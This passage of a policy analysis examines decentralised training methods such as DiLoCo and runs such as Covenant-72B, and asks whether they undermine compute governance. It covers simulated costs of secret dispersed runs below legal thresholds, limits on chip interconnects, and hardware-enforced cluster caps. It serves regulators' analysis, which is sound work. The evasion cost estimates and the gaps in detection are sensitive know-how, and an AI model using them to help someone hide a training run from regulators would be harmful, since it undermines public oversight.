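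The average data rate is also a poor guide to how fast the link must be. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model with 405 billion weights and estimated the bandwidth needed to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. Data-parallel training needed 324 Gbit/s. DiLoCo with H = 100 moved only a hundredth of the data but still needed 34 Gbit/s, about a tenth as much, because it sends its data in a burst at each synchronisation. Streaming DiLoCo spreads each burst over time, and in simulations by Douillard and colleagues it needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s for models of up to 100 billion weights.

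The number of chips is missing from the formula, and it enters only through the step time. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, a step on B tokens takes 6 × N × B / F seconds on a replica that performs F operations per second. Put that into the formula and N cancels:

traffic per replica ≈ (b × F) / (3 × c × H × B)

A model twice the size sends twice as much data but takes twice as long per step, so average traffic stays the same. Someone who measured the traffic between two sites would learn only the ratio of computing speed to batch size, divided by unknown values of H and c, which is not enough to calculate the run's total compute.

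### What the experiments found

Some experiments compare DiLoCo with data-parallel training under matched conditions, but only with models of modest size. Other experiments used larger models and trained them over real distances, but had no matched baseline.

| Experiment | Weights | Replicas | Distance | Communication | Quality against centralised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 10 billion | Up to 8 | Simulated | H = 30 | At 10 billion: loss 0.2% lower with 2 replicas, 0.3% higher with 4 |
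| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Several continents | H = 100, 8-bit updates | No matched baseline |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 | Open internet | H = 30, SparseLoCo | Close to two older models, not matched |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, quality tests, 2026 | Up to 9 billion | 8 | Not a distance test | H = 24, in fragments | Equal on text, slightly lower on images |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, distance test, 2026 | 12 billion | 8 | Four US regions | 2–5 Gbit/s links | Speed only |

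In the cleanest comparison of DiLoCo with data-parallel training, Charles and colleagues trained models of nine sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion weights. At each size, every method got the same total number of tokens, so with more replicas, each replica trained on fewer tokens. With two replicas, DiLoCo had a lower loss than data-parallel training at 2.4 billion weights and above.

However, some of that success comes from DiLoCo's outer momentum step, which helps even without distribution. DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, beat data-parallel training at every model size. At 2.4 billion weights, the loss was 0.4% below the data-parallel baseline with one replica and 1.1% above it with eight. The comparison with the baseline therefore understates the effect of splitting the run eight ways, which raised the loss by about 1.5%.

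The company Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1 and approved its contributors in advance. According to Lidin and colleagues, each group of chips trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes synchronising, so the chips were computing 82% of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the run used 6 × 10^22 FLOP. It rates the finished model, which has ten billion weights, about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained with a similar amount of compute. This suggests that INTELLECT-1 performs reasonably well for the compute it used, though not for a model of its size.

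Covenant-72B was the largest decentralised pre-training run when Lidin and colleagues reported it in March 2026. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that is 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times INTELLECT-1 and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 17 and a maximum of 20 per round.

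If anyone can join, people may submit junk or copy each other's work to collect the rewards. So in each round a validator program took a sample of the updates and checked whether each one improved the model's predictions, especially on the data the participant was supposed to have used. It then chose which updates to include.

The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and paused for about 70 seconds to communicate, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give the limits on each node as 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. These limits are hard to reconcile with the compression they describe. In a full round of 20 compressed updates, each participant would download about 37 gigabytes, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, far longer than the 70-second pause. The limits may have applied to each of a participant's eight chips, not to the participant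 as a whole. Averaged over a round, each participant's traffic would be around 240 megabits per second down and 12 up.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Two models trained on conventional clusters scored slightly lower. LLM360 K2, with 65 billion weights, scored 65.5%, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, behind K2 at 82.9% and LLaMA-2 at 84.3%. Covenant-72B trained on fewer tokens than either, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and the training data differed, so better data could be making up for a loss from the training method. The comparison shows that such a run can produce a working model of this size, but not how much better the same chips would have done in one building.

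The same group had already used the method at a smaller scale. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes training a model of 8 billion weights over the internet with open participation. Lidin and colleagues report that communication took about 12 seconds for every 4.5 minutes of computing.

Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo on versions of its Gemma 4 models. At 9 billion weights, training with eight replicas gave average scores of 68.0% on text benchmarks and 55.3% on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for data-parallel training. The image scores were slightly lower at all three model sizes in that comparison. The gap closed with longer training. After a trillion tokens, models with 5 billion weights scored about the same with either method on both kinds of benchmark. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Acker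 and colleagues (2025), who found that their own version of DiLoCo did worse than data-parallel training and that later fine-tuning did not repair the damage. So the method seems to depend on careful tuning.

For the distance test, the team spread eight replicas across the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. Decoupled DiLoCo ran about as fast as it did with all the replicas in one data centre, while data-parallel training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team concedes that the comparison was somewhat contrived, because a company planning ordinary training over that distance would have reserved more bandwidth. It published no quality scores for this run. Douillard says that existing internet connections between data centres could provide the 2 to 5 Gbit/s of bandwidth used in the test.

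The largest matched comparison of quality in these experiments is Google's, which used a model with 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than 1/300 of the EU's threshold and 1/3,000 of California's. Equal quality at frontier scale is an extrapolation, though the trend with model size gives some reason to expect it.

### What gets worse with more replicas

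When the total amount of data is fixed, adding replicas means each one sees less data and computes its updates from smaller batches. The replicas also drift apart between synchronisations. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the replicas' changes to the shared model are almost at right angles to one another, so averaging them cancels much of the movement. If M changes are equally long and at right angles, their average is 1/√M as long as each, so with 16 replicas the shared model would move only a quarter as far as each replica did.

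The proposed remedy is to average the lengths and the directions separately. In a test with 16 replicas and 2 billion weights, this raised the average image score from 28.2% to 33.6%. Eight replicas still scored higher, at 37.6%.

Charles and colleagues found that at 2.4 billion weights, training with eight replicas ended with a loss 1.1% higher than data-parallel training. Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in compute. By their fitted curve, the eight-replica run used about 25% more compute than data-parallel training would need to reach the same loss. At 35 million weights, the loss was 3.9% higher, which corresponds to more than double the compute.

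Using the same study, Epoch AI estimates that going from one replica to eight multiplies the compute needed by about 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 replicas would need about six times the compute of a centralised run. Epoch AI rightly calls this calculation naive, since it extrapolates from eight replicas to more than a thousand times as many.

Perplexity improved as replicas were added in the original DiLoCo paper, but this doesn't contradict the findings above, because each new replica came with its own data and compute. Going from 8 replicas to 64 used eight times as much of both and improved perplexity by less than 1%, from 15.08 to 14.95, so most of the extra work was wasted.

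Practical problems also grow with the number of machines. There are more failures and more waiting for the slowest machine, which Decoupled DiLoCo addresses. With SparseLoCo, each replica has to download more as replicas are added. In an open run, the organisers can't be sure how many participants will join. Covenant-72B's team had to extend its training schedule partway through because fewer had joined than planned.

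Anyone training a large model therefore has a reason to prefer a few big replicas over many small ones. A replica can be a whole data centre, using ordinary data-parallel training inside. The penalty for splitting training between two data centres of 50,000 chips each would be almost zero, on the evidence so far, but it would be heavy for thousands of home computers.

### Why large models suffer less

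The penalty for rare synchronisation shrinks as models grow. With four replicas, Charles and colleagues measured a loss 2.0% above the baseline at 35 million weights and 0.3% above it at 2.4 billion. They also varied H from 1 to 300 and found that the loss rose more slowly with H in larger models. They concluded that developers can synchronise large models quite infrequently.

Nobody has fully explained the trend. Douillard and colleagues suggested in 2023 that averaging weights causes less interference in larger models, in line with earlier research on merging models. A larger network may have more room for two replicas to learn different things without overwriting each other.

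The gap may also be levelling off. With four replicas, it was still about 0.3% at both 4 billion and 10 billion weights. The researchers had tuned the settings thoroughly only up to 2.4 billion weights and predicted them for the two larger models, so imperfect settings could explain this. They did not test eight replicas at those sizes.

Another reason is that developers tend to use bigger batches for bigger models, which means more computing between exchanges. By the second traffic formula, a larger B lowers the average traffic for the same computing speed. DiLoCo also tolerates large batches better than data-parallel training does. If each step takes longer, Streaming DiLoCo has more time to communicate while the chips are computing. In Douillard and colleagues' simulations, the bandwidth that data-parallel training needed tripled between 1 billion and 100 billion weights, while Streaming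 DiLoCo's stayed roughly constant.

This is a problem for detecting large training runs by their network traffic, because the frontier models that a regulator most wants to find probably lose the least from infrequent synchronisation.

### Who trains this way, and why

The largest developers spread runs over several sites mainly because of electricity. Epoch AI gives the example of a 10-gigawatt run split between ten one-gigawatt sites.

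Google also wants to use chips that would otherwise stand idle. A company with data centres around the world has spare capacity in different places at different hours, and older chips that no longer match the new ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a day-and-night cycle in which a run with four replicas could sometimes borrow twelve more. The extra replicas cut training time by 38% with Decoupled DiLoCo and by 20% with data-parallel training, for the same total compute. The researchers also trained a model on two generations of Google's chips at once without losing quality.

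People who own little hardware can pool it, as volunteers did when they lent their home computers to Folding@home to simulate proteins. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis Research has trained a language model with 7.5 billion weights through a volunteer network, splitting the model between machines so that nobody had to hold all of it. Universities with a few hundred chips each could also combine them, and links between campuses would be fast enough for DiLoCo. Covenant-72B was less like Folding@home, because its organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips, and rewarded participants through a blockchain-based scheme.

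Private data is another reason to use these methods, and it was the original reason for federated averaging. A group of hospitals might want a shared model but have no right to send patient records to one another. With DiLoCo, each could train on its own records and send only changes to the weights. In the 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues gave each of eight replicas a different kind of text, and the result was as good as with a random mix. This matters because the hospitals' data would differ, which might be expected to make their replicas diverge. FlexOlmo, whose contributors train experts on their own data and merge them later, has much the same aim.

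Others object to a few companies controlling AI. Lidin and colleagues present Covenant-72B as a way to open up the training of large models to people who can't afford a giant cluster, and they released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. This is a reasonable political aim, and many people who worry about AI safety also worry about concentrated power. But it conflicts with compute governance, which is easier when only a few companies can train large models. Epoch AI similarly concludes that decentralised projects limit what a government can regulate by watching large data centres.

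Epoch AI doesn't expect frontier companies to train over the public internet, since they can afford better links. Synchronisation between distant chips will therefore tend to come from large companies linking their own sites and small ones gathering whatever chips they can find, both for good reasons. An alarm for any exchange of model updates between distant groups of chips would have flagged Prime Intellect, Covenant-72B's participants and Google's test across four regions, though none of those runs came near a compute threshold.

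## How large a dispersed run could become and what it would cost

Nobody has published an experiment with small, scattered sites near a legal compute threshold. Covenant-72B, trained over the open internet, reached about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Estimates of how much further such a run could go therefore come from simulation. Robi Rahman built a detailed simulator for *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI until it is safe.

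MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) responds to a weakness in MIRI's own draft of an international agreement. The draft would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about two ordinary AI servers. The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 was more than 6,000 times higher. The draft also covers smaller groups of chips that work together over a network, so a secret dispersed run would break the rules. But an inspector who found one small site might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger group.

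Rahman simulated a well-funded developer training a large model at sites below that limit. The sites have 100-megabit internet connections, a government is looking for them, and the run must finish within about two years.

### Two measures of compute

The simulator starts from nominal compute, which is every operation the chips perform on training, and applies two corrections:

local-equivalent compute = nominal compute × η

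quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

Local-equivalent compute is what the work would be worth if the chips had all been in one cluster. The efficiency factor η is a fraction between 0 and 1, and it is the product of four others:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- η_H is the loss from synchronising rarely, which lets the replicas drift apart. For a model with 250 billion weights that synchronises every 50 steps, it is about 0.91.
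- η_comp is the loss from compressing the updates. Rahman sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging many replicas that have learned from different data. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and is usually the largest penalty by far.
- η_act applies only if one copy of the model is spread over several sites. The sites then have to compress the intermediate results they pass to one another, which makes the training less accurate.

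The other correction, χ, penalises a model that is too small for its training budget. For any amount of compute there is a best balance between model size and the amount of training text, a result known as Chinchilla scaling after the DeepMind model that demonstrated it. In Rahman's figures the balance is about 25 tokens per weight. A small site has too little memory for a very large model, so the developer trains a smaller one on far too much text. A larger model trained on less text would have reached the same quality with less compute.

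In the run that reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Multiplying this by an η of 0.37 gives 1.0 × 10^25 of local-equivalent compute, and multiplying that by a χ of 0.625 gives a quality-adjusted total of about 6.4 × 10^24.

### What the money buys

The costs below are Rahman's estimates for the cheapest hardware that reaches each target, excluding buildings, electricity and staff. The nominal figures are local-equivalent compute divided by η.

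| Hardware cost | Nominal compute (FLOP) | Local-equivalent | Quality-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| $91 million | 8.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman presents the $1.6 million run as the price of evading a proposed international limit of 10^24 FLOP, the $31 million run as the price of evading the EU's threshold, and the $3.8 billion run as the price of evading California's.

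The quality-adjusted column is much less alarming than those prices suggest. Going from $31 million to $3.8 billion multiplies the cost by more than 120 but the quality-adjusted compute by only 3.3. The most expensive run would take the dispersed developer about two years and reach 2.1 × 10^25 quality-adjusted FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month.

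So it is hard to accept Rahman's conclusion that dispersed training below the registration limit could match current frontier models. Rahman argues that χ is too harsh, because developers deliberately train fairly small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. That is fair for modest amounts of extra text, but the $3.8 billion run uses 51 times the ideal amount.

The nominal column matters more, though, to a regulator deciding whether somebody has broken the law. SB 53 counts all the operations used in training, however inefficiently they were used. The $441 million run would use about two and a half times California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the $91 million run would come close to the threshold. The study's figures therefore imply that exceeding the threshold costs far less than $3.8 billion, although it would cost far more than that to get a model as good as one trained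 efficiently with 10^26 operations.

The two most expensive runs perform the same number of operations, yet one costs nearly nine times as much as the other, seemingly because its chips are idle most of the time. At the study's prices, $3.8 billion buys about 75,000 H100s. If they ran for the full two years, they would do only about 3% of the work they were capable of, presumably because they are otherwise idle until intermediate results arrive over slow connections. Rahman notes that costs rise much less steeply if the sites can be larger.

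### How far to trust the simulator

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 replicas. The conclusions extrapolate from those results by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of replicas. The estimate for 10^24 is fairly reliable, since a run of that size needs few replicas and only about three times Covenant-72B's compute, but the estimate for 10^26 is closer to a guess. With more cautious values for η_act, the quality-adjusted compute of a run with 2,000 sites falls by 49%.

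The quality adjustment is also an extrapolation. It relies on a scaling law that DeepMind fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Rahman says the error above that scale could be in either direction.

Some of the simulator's other assumptions have proved too pessimistic. It originally assumed that a run could compress its updates 16-fold, but Covenant-72B later compressed them 146-fold with little apparent harm. Its penalty for adding replicas is also heavier than the naive one in the previous section. For several hundred sites, the simulator estimates that the developer would use 6.6 times the compute of a centralised run, while Epoch AI's rule of a 1.5-fold penalty for every eightfold increase in replicas gives about 3.5 times.

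Rahman understates the problem of finding enough data. Rahman assumes that the developer has enough good text to avoid repeating any, and puts the need at tens of trillions of tokens. But the $3.8 billion run trains a model of 180 billion weights with 2.5 × 10^26 operations. At six operations per weight per token, that takes about 235 trillion tokens, fifteen times what Llama 3.1-405B used. The developer would have to repeat text many times or generate new text, which would take more compute.

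Then there is the two-year limit, which comes from a formula for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are the annual growth in hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. If they are high, a developer who starts later with better chips and more money will overtake one who started early. At today's rates the formula gives about four and a half months. Rahman gets 740 days by assuming that an international agreement has slowed software progress to 50% a year, hardware to 6% and investment to 3%.

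That is reasonable for testing MIRI's agreement, but it makes the prices for the EU and California misleading, because neither law has slowed the field or requires anyone to register a cluster of 17 chips. A developer who wanted the same number of operations in four and a half months would need more than five times as much hardware. By the published figures, the $31 million fleet would complete a quarter of its operations in six months, or about 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. These figures don't support Rahman's claim that the runs would pass the thresholds by wide margins even in that time.

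Training runs have been getting longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to this. A secret run has a reason to be quick, however, because each extra month raises the chance that someone finds it.

### What per-chip budgets would change

The simulation limits the size of each site but does not meter the chips. If every chip also needed a licence, a developer could no longer rely on smuggled hardware. But chips without meters will stay useful for years, as Rahman points out, so a developer could build a secret fleet from those instead.

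If instead all the chips are licensed and each stays within its budget, the run can go ahead, for the reasons in the first section, but its inefficiency means it needs more licences. The $441 million run performs 6.6 times as many operations as a centralised run would need, so a regulator who rationed total licensed work would hurt a dispersed developer much more than one with a single large cluster.

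A dispersed run's measured usage would depend heavily on whether the meter counted operations or clock cycles. In the $3.8 billion run, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10^20 operations a month, roughly a seventh of the monthly budget in the first section's example, so a meter that counted operations would show 75,000 lightly used chips. Counting clock cycles would include the time chips spent waiting, and the run would use up about 1.9 million chip-months, compared with 97,500 for an efficient run of 10^26 operations. This favours counting clock cycles, as Petrie prefers, though the licence issuer would still have to work out that the chips were part of the same run.

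### Pooling chips over the internet

Most people who train models over the internet aren't trying to hide it, and they struggle mainly to find enough chips. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest centralised models. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, runs over the internet would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years, in 2031.

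Bandwidth probably won't stop dispersed runs from growing. Epoch AI calculates that stronger compression alone would have let INTELLECT-1's organisers train a model eight times larger, with about 64 times the compute. But the largest active network it found, which trained Covenant-72B, ran at about 1/300 of the training speed of a frontier data centre.

To judge how much such networks could grow, Epoch AI looked at two older projects. The volunteer network Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which would add up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

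Both comparisons are generous to dispersed training. With the sixfold penalty that Epoch AI suggests for 10,000 replicas, 100 days of Folding@home's computing would be equivalent to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Bitcoin mining machines can't train language models, so that comparison shows only how much money a reward scheme can attract. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is technically feasible at frontier scale but unlikely to catch up this decade. That seems right so far, since Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP in March 2026, which is within the range that Epoch AI had already reported.

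### Linking very large sites

A company that can build its own data centres and cables has far fewer problems. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. About 3.7 million chips would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train xAI's 2025 model Grok 4.

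In this plan, the sites synchronise at every step, as they would in one building, instead of using DiLoCo or a similar method, so the model loses no quality. Each step takes just under five seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. A signal crosses the 4,800 kilometres of fibre in 24 milliseconds, so most of the quarter-second is spent sending the gradients of a model with 72 trillion weights. That requires a link of 6 million gigabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

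Epoch AI estimates that such a network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Companies would still prefer a single campus where they can get the power for it, because multiple sites have more points of failure and need permits from many authorities.

Even the smallest of the 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 chips, with more than 15,000 times the computing power that MIRI's draft allows an unregistered cluster. A regulator could easily find sites this large, but would have to establish that all 23 were working on the same model.

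### Whether frontier-scale sites stay visible

In Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own data centres capable of supplying a frontier run, even one split between several locations. A government can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Anyone who tried to avoid notice by building many small sites would need a lot of money and scarce chips, and would have to do conspicuous construction work to lay the fibre.

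The argument about ownership is strong, because Rahman's most expensive run needs 75,000 chips and few buyers could acquire that many unnoticed. The record size for an AI data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Trenches dug for new fibre could reveal a dispersed run like the 23-site plan, but a regulator can't count on seeing them. Google's later test across four regions needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing lines can carry.

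Transformer also says its reassurance might not last, because developers can disperse reinforcement learning more easily than pre-training, and reinforcement learning has become a major source of progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on data that Anthropic released in December, describes OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 as almost identical on a measure of pre-training quality. On Anthropic's index of overall ability, o3 scores 149 and GPT-4o scores 127. Rahman simulated only pre-training, so if more of a model's ability comes from later stages, a mediocre base model from a dispersed run is less of a handicap than the quality-adjusted figures imply.

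### The frontier in 2026

These estimates should be compared with what leading developers actually use, which is less than many people thought. The largest known run is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If that record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by the middle of 2026. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released during the year had used less than 10^26 FLOP.

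There may be exceptions. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship from June, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the company's next big pre-training run will take 1.5 × 10^27.

| Run | FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | Completed in 2026 |
| Small secret sites, $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | Simulated, quality-adjusted |
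| Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 | Comparison, no penalty applied |
| Small secret sites, $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | Simulated, quality-adjusted |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10^26 | Developer's statement |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's guess |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Bitcoin-sized investment | 3 × 10^27 | Comparison |
| 23 linked sites, 10 gigawatts | 5 × 10^28 | Engineering estimate |

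Anthropic's disclosure lowers the estimated gap in training compute between Covenant-72B and a leading model from about a thousandfold to about two hundredfold or less. backslashN calls this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because unmonitored hardware may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and that the strongest models may still need more than 10^26 operations.

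Nesov is right that this is the crux, but the amount of compute needed keeps falling. Rahman's formula for today's conditions uses an estimate that pre-training becomes three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, which the $441 million fleet could just manage even after quality adjustment. The model would then be two years behind the frontier, and its developer would need to know techniques that the leading companies guard closely. The two-year lag would be little comfort to a regulator worried about a fixed level of danger.

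Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks developers may become able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported. That would bring more of the capable models under the rules, but much smaller fleets could also cross the threshold. On Rahman's figures, $31 million of hardware at small sites would perform more than 2 × 10^25 operations in two years, while crossing 10^26 would take between $91 million and $441 million.

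## Limiting and monitoring the links between groups of chips

A dispersed run costs more when its sites exchange data more slowly, so a regulator could try to control the links between chips as well as the chips themselves. If small groups of chips can't exchange enough data to train a model together, no run can be larger than one group can do alone. The RAND report that introduced per-chip budgets in 2024 also proposed such a limit, and engineers tested two prototypes in 2026.

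### What the wiring reveals

Links between AI chips get much slower with distance. Engineers usually give network speeds in bits per second and file sizes in bytes of eight bits each, so 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) is 8 megabits per second (Mbit/s).

Inside a server or rack, chips exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives about 600 GB/s for well-equipped servers of Nvidia A100s, an older data-centre chip. Across a data hall, a network of switches called a fabric lets any server reach any other. Each link between racks carries 100 to 800 gigabits per second, according to Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, and links that carry 1.6 terabits per second are arriving this year. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) calls the links within one system the scale-up network and those across racks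 and data centres the scale-out network. Outside the building, connections can be thousands of times slower. The average American broadband customer downloads at 310 Mbit/s and uploads at 57 Mbit/s.

An inspector who knows how chips are wired together can tell how many of them could train one model in the ordinary way. Ten thousand chips could do it on a fast fabric, but not in separate racks with only office-grade connections. The wiring doesn't show whether the chips are actually training a model together. O'Gara and colleagues point out a more modest use for this information. An auditor checking a developer's reported compute needs to know which devices were in the cluster, or the developer could leave some out.

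Legal definitions of a cluster have already included network speed. Executive Order 14110 covered clusters with networking above 100 gigabits per second, and the rule proposed to implement it would have raised the threshold to 300. Google's test across four regions used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, so its sites would not have counted as one cluster however many chips they held. Any definition with a minimum link speed excludes training runs spread across sites with slower links between them.

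### An export rule based on link speed

The United States has also used link speed to decide which chips a company may export. In October 2022, it restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing performance with the ability to exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers. The H800 did the arithmetic used in AI as fast as the H100, but Nvidia had cut the speed of its direct links to other chips from 900 to 400 GB/s.

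The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* puts the run at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of work into coping with the slower links. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, arranged the calculations so that chips could compute while data was in transit, and sent each token to experts on at most four servers.

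DeepSeek's pre-training worked well despite the restrictions on its chips. DeepSeek reports using 2.66 million chip-hours, which implies that each chip averaged about 35% of its rated 16-bit speed. That is normal for a large run on unrestricted chips, but it overstates how efficiently DeepSeek used its chips, because they did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, which is faster.

In October 2023, more than a year before V3 came out, the US government had replaced the link-speed test with one based on computing performance. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, the government formalised a decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200's links are as fast as the H100's.

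The export rule was a very weak limit on links, so V3 doesn't show that such limits fail. The rule led Nvidia to slow the links inside a server by a little over half, but it didn't slow the links between servers or restrict how many chips a buyer could connect. The proposals below would cut the speed between groups of chips by a factor of thousands or more.

### The Fixed Set proposal

In Fixed Set, a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues, the manufacturer or regulator assigns each chip to a small group, often called a pod. Chips in the same pod communicate at full speed, but everything entering or leaving the pod goes over a very slow link. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser version, with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them. A regulator could raise that cap for an approved run, whereas chips in fixed pods would be of little use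 to anyone for frontier training.

Fixed Set relies on training needing far more data transfer between pods than inference does. When a pod answers customers' questions, only text goes in and out, and the copies of the model on different pods have no gradients to exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights and 1.3 terabytes of gradients. With a training step every 10 seconds, a group of chips would send and receive about 260 GB/s in total. A pod of 72 chips answering questions at full speed would need about 1.4 MB/s, almost 200,000 times less.

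In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest, for an example pod of 128 chips, more than 400 gigabits per second inside the pod and about 1 megabit per second outside it, to make large training runs 100 times slower. They consider this one of the more promising ways to verify a treaty because inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code, which two rival governments might accept.

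A link limit would also fix the main problem with lowering per-chip budgets, which is that keeping a million chips under a combined threshold of 10^26 FLOP would leave each chip only about three days of work. If only 128 chips can work together, each can have 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 would take more than 60 years to use that up, so the budget would no longer restrict anyone whose work stayed within one group. Kulp and colleagues proposed both mechanisms, which make much more sense when used together.

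All of this depends on pods being unable to combine, and a hundredfold slowdown doesn't guarantee that. At 40% utilisation, a single pod of 128 H100s would take more than six years to do 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. A site with 1,000 of these pods could do it in 2.3 days without a link limit, or in seven and a half months if a limit made it 100 times slower. Sarbakysh and Moskvin are not very worried about developers training for longer, since a sensible limit would slow them by about 100 times. That is reasonable for California's threshold, which the slowed site would take six years to reach, but not for the EU's.

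### A maximum cluster size

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) turns Fixed Set into a rule that chips could apply themselves. In its design, flexHEG, a sealed enclosure holds each AI chip and a small secure processor that controls everything going in and out. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the chip disables itself permanently.

By default, each chip communicates with others only very slowly. An owner can ask a set of chips to form a cluster. Their secure processors check that they all agree on the list of members, using the authenticated connections that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) requires. They also add up the members' rated speeds. If the total in FLOP/s is below the limit, the chips can communicate at full speed with one another but not with anything else.

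Limiting FLOP/s is better than limiting the number of chips, because a cluster of new chips can be several times as powerful as one with the same number of old ones.

The limits have two exceptions. Data can leave a cluster quickly if only that cluster can decrypt it, which lets the owner make backups. The secure processors could also lift the limits for a workload that a regulator has signed, such as running a model known to be safe.

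Petrie and colleagues suggest two ways to choose the maximum cluster size. One is for a regulator to start from the compute threshold for dangerous models and set the limit so low that even many small clusters together could not feasibly reach the threshold. This requires estimating how much the slow links between clusters would slow down training across them. They recommend erring on the low side, since better algorithms will keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

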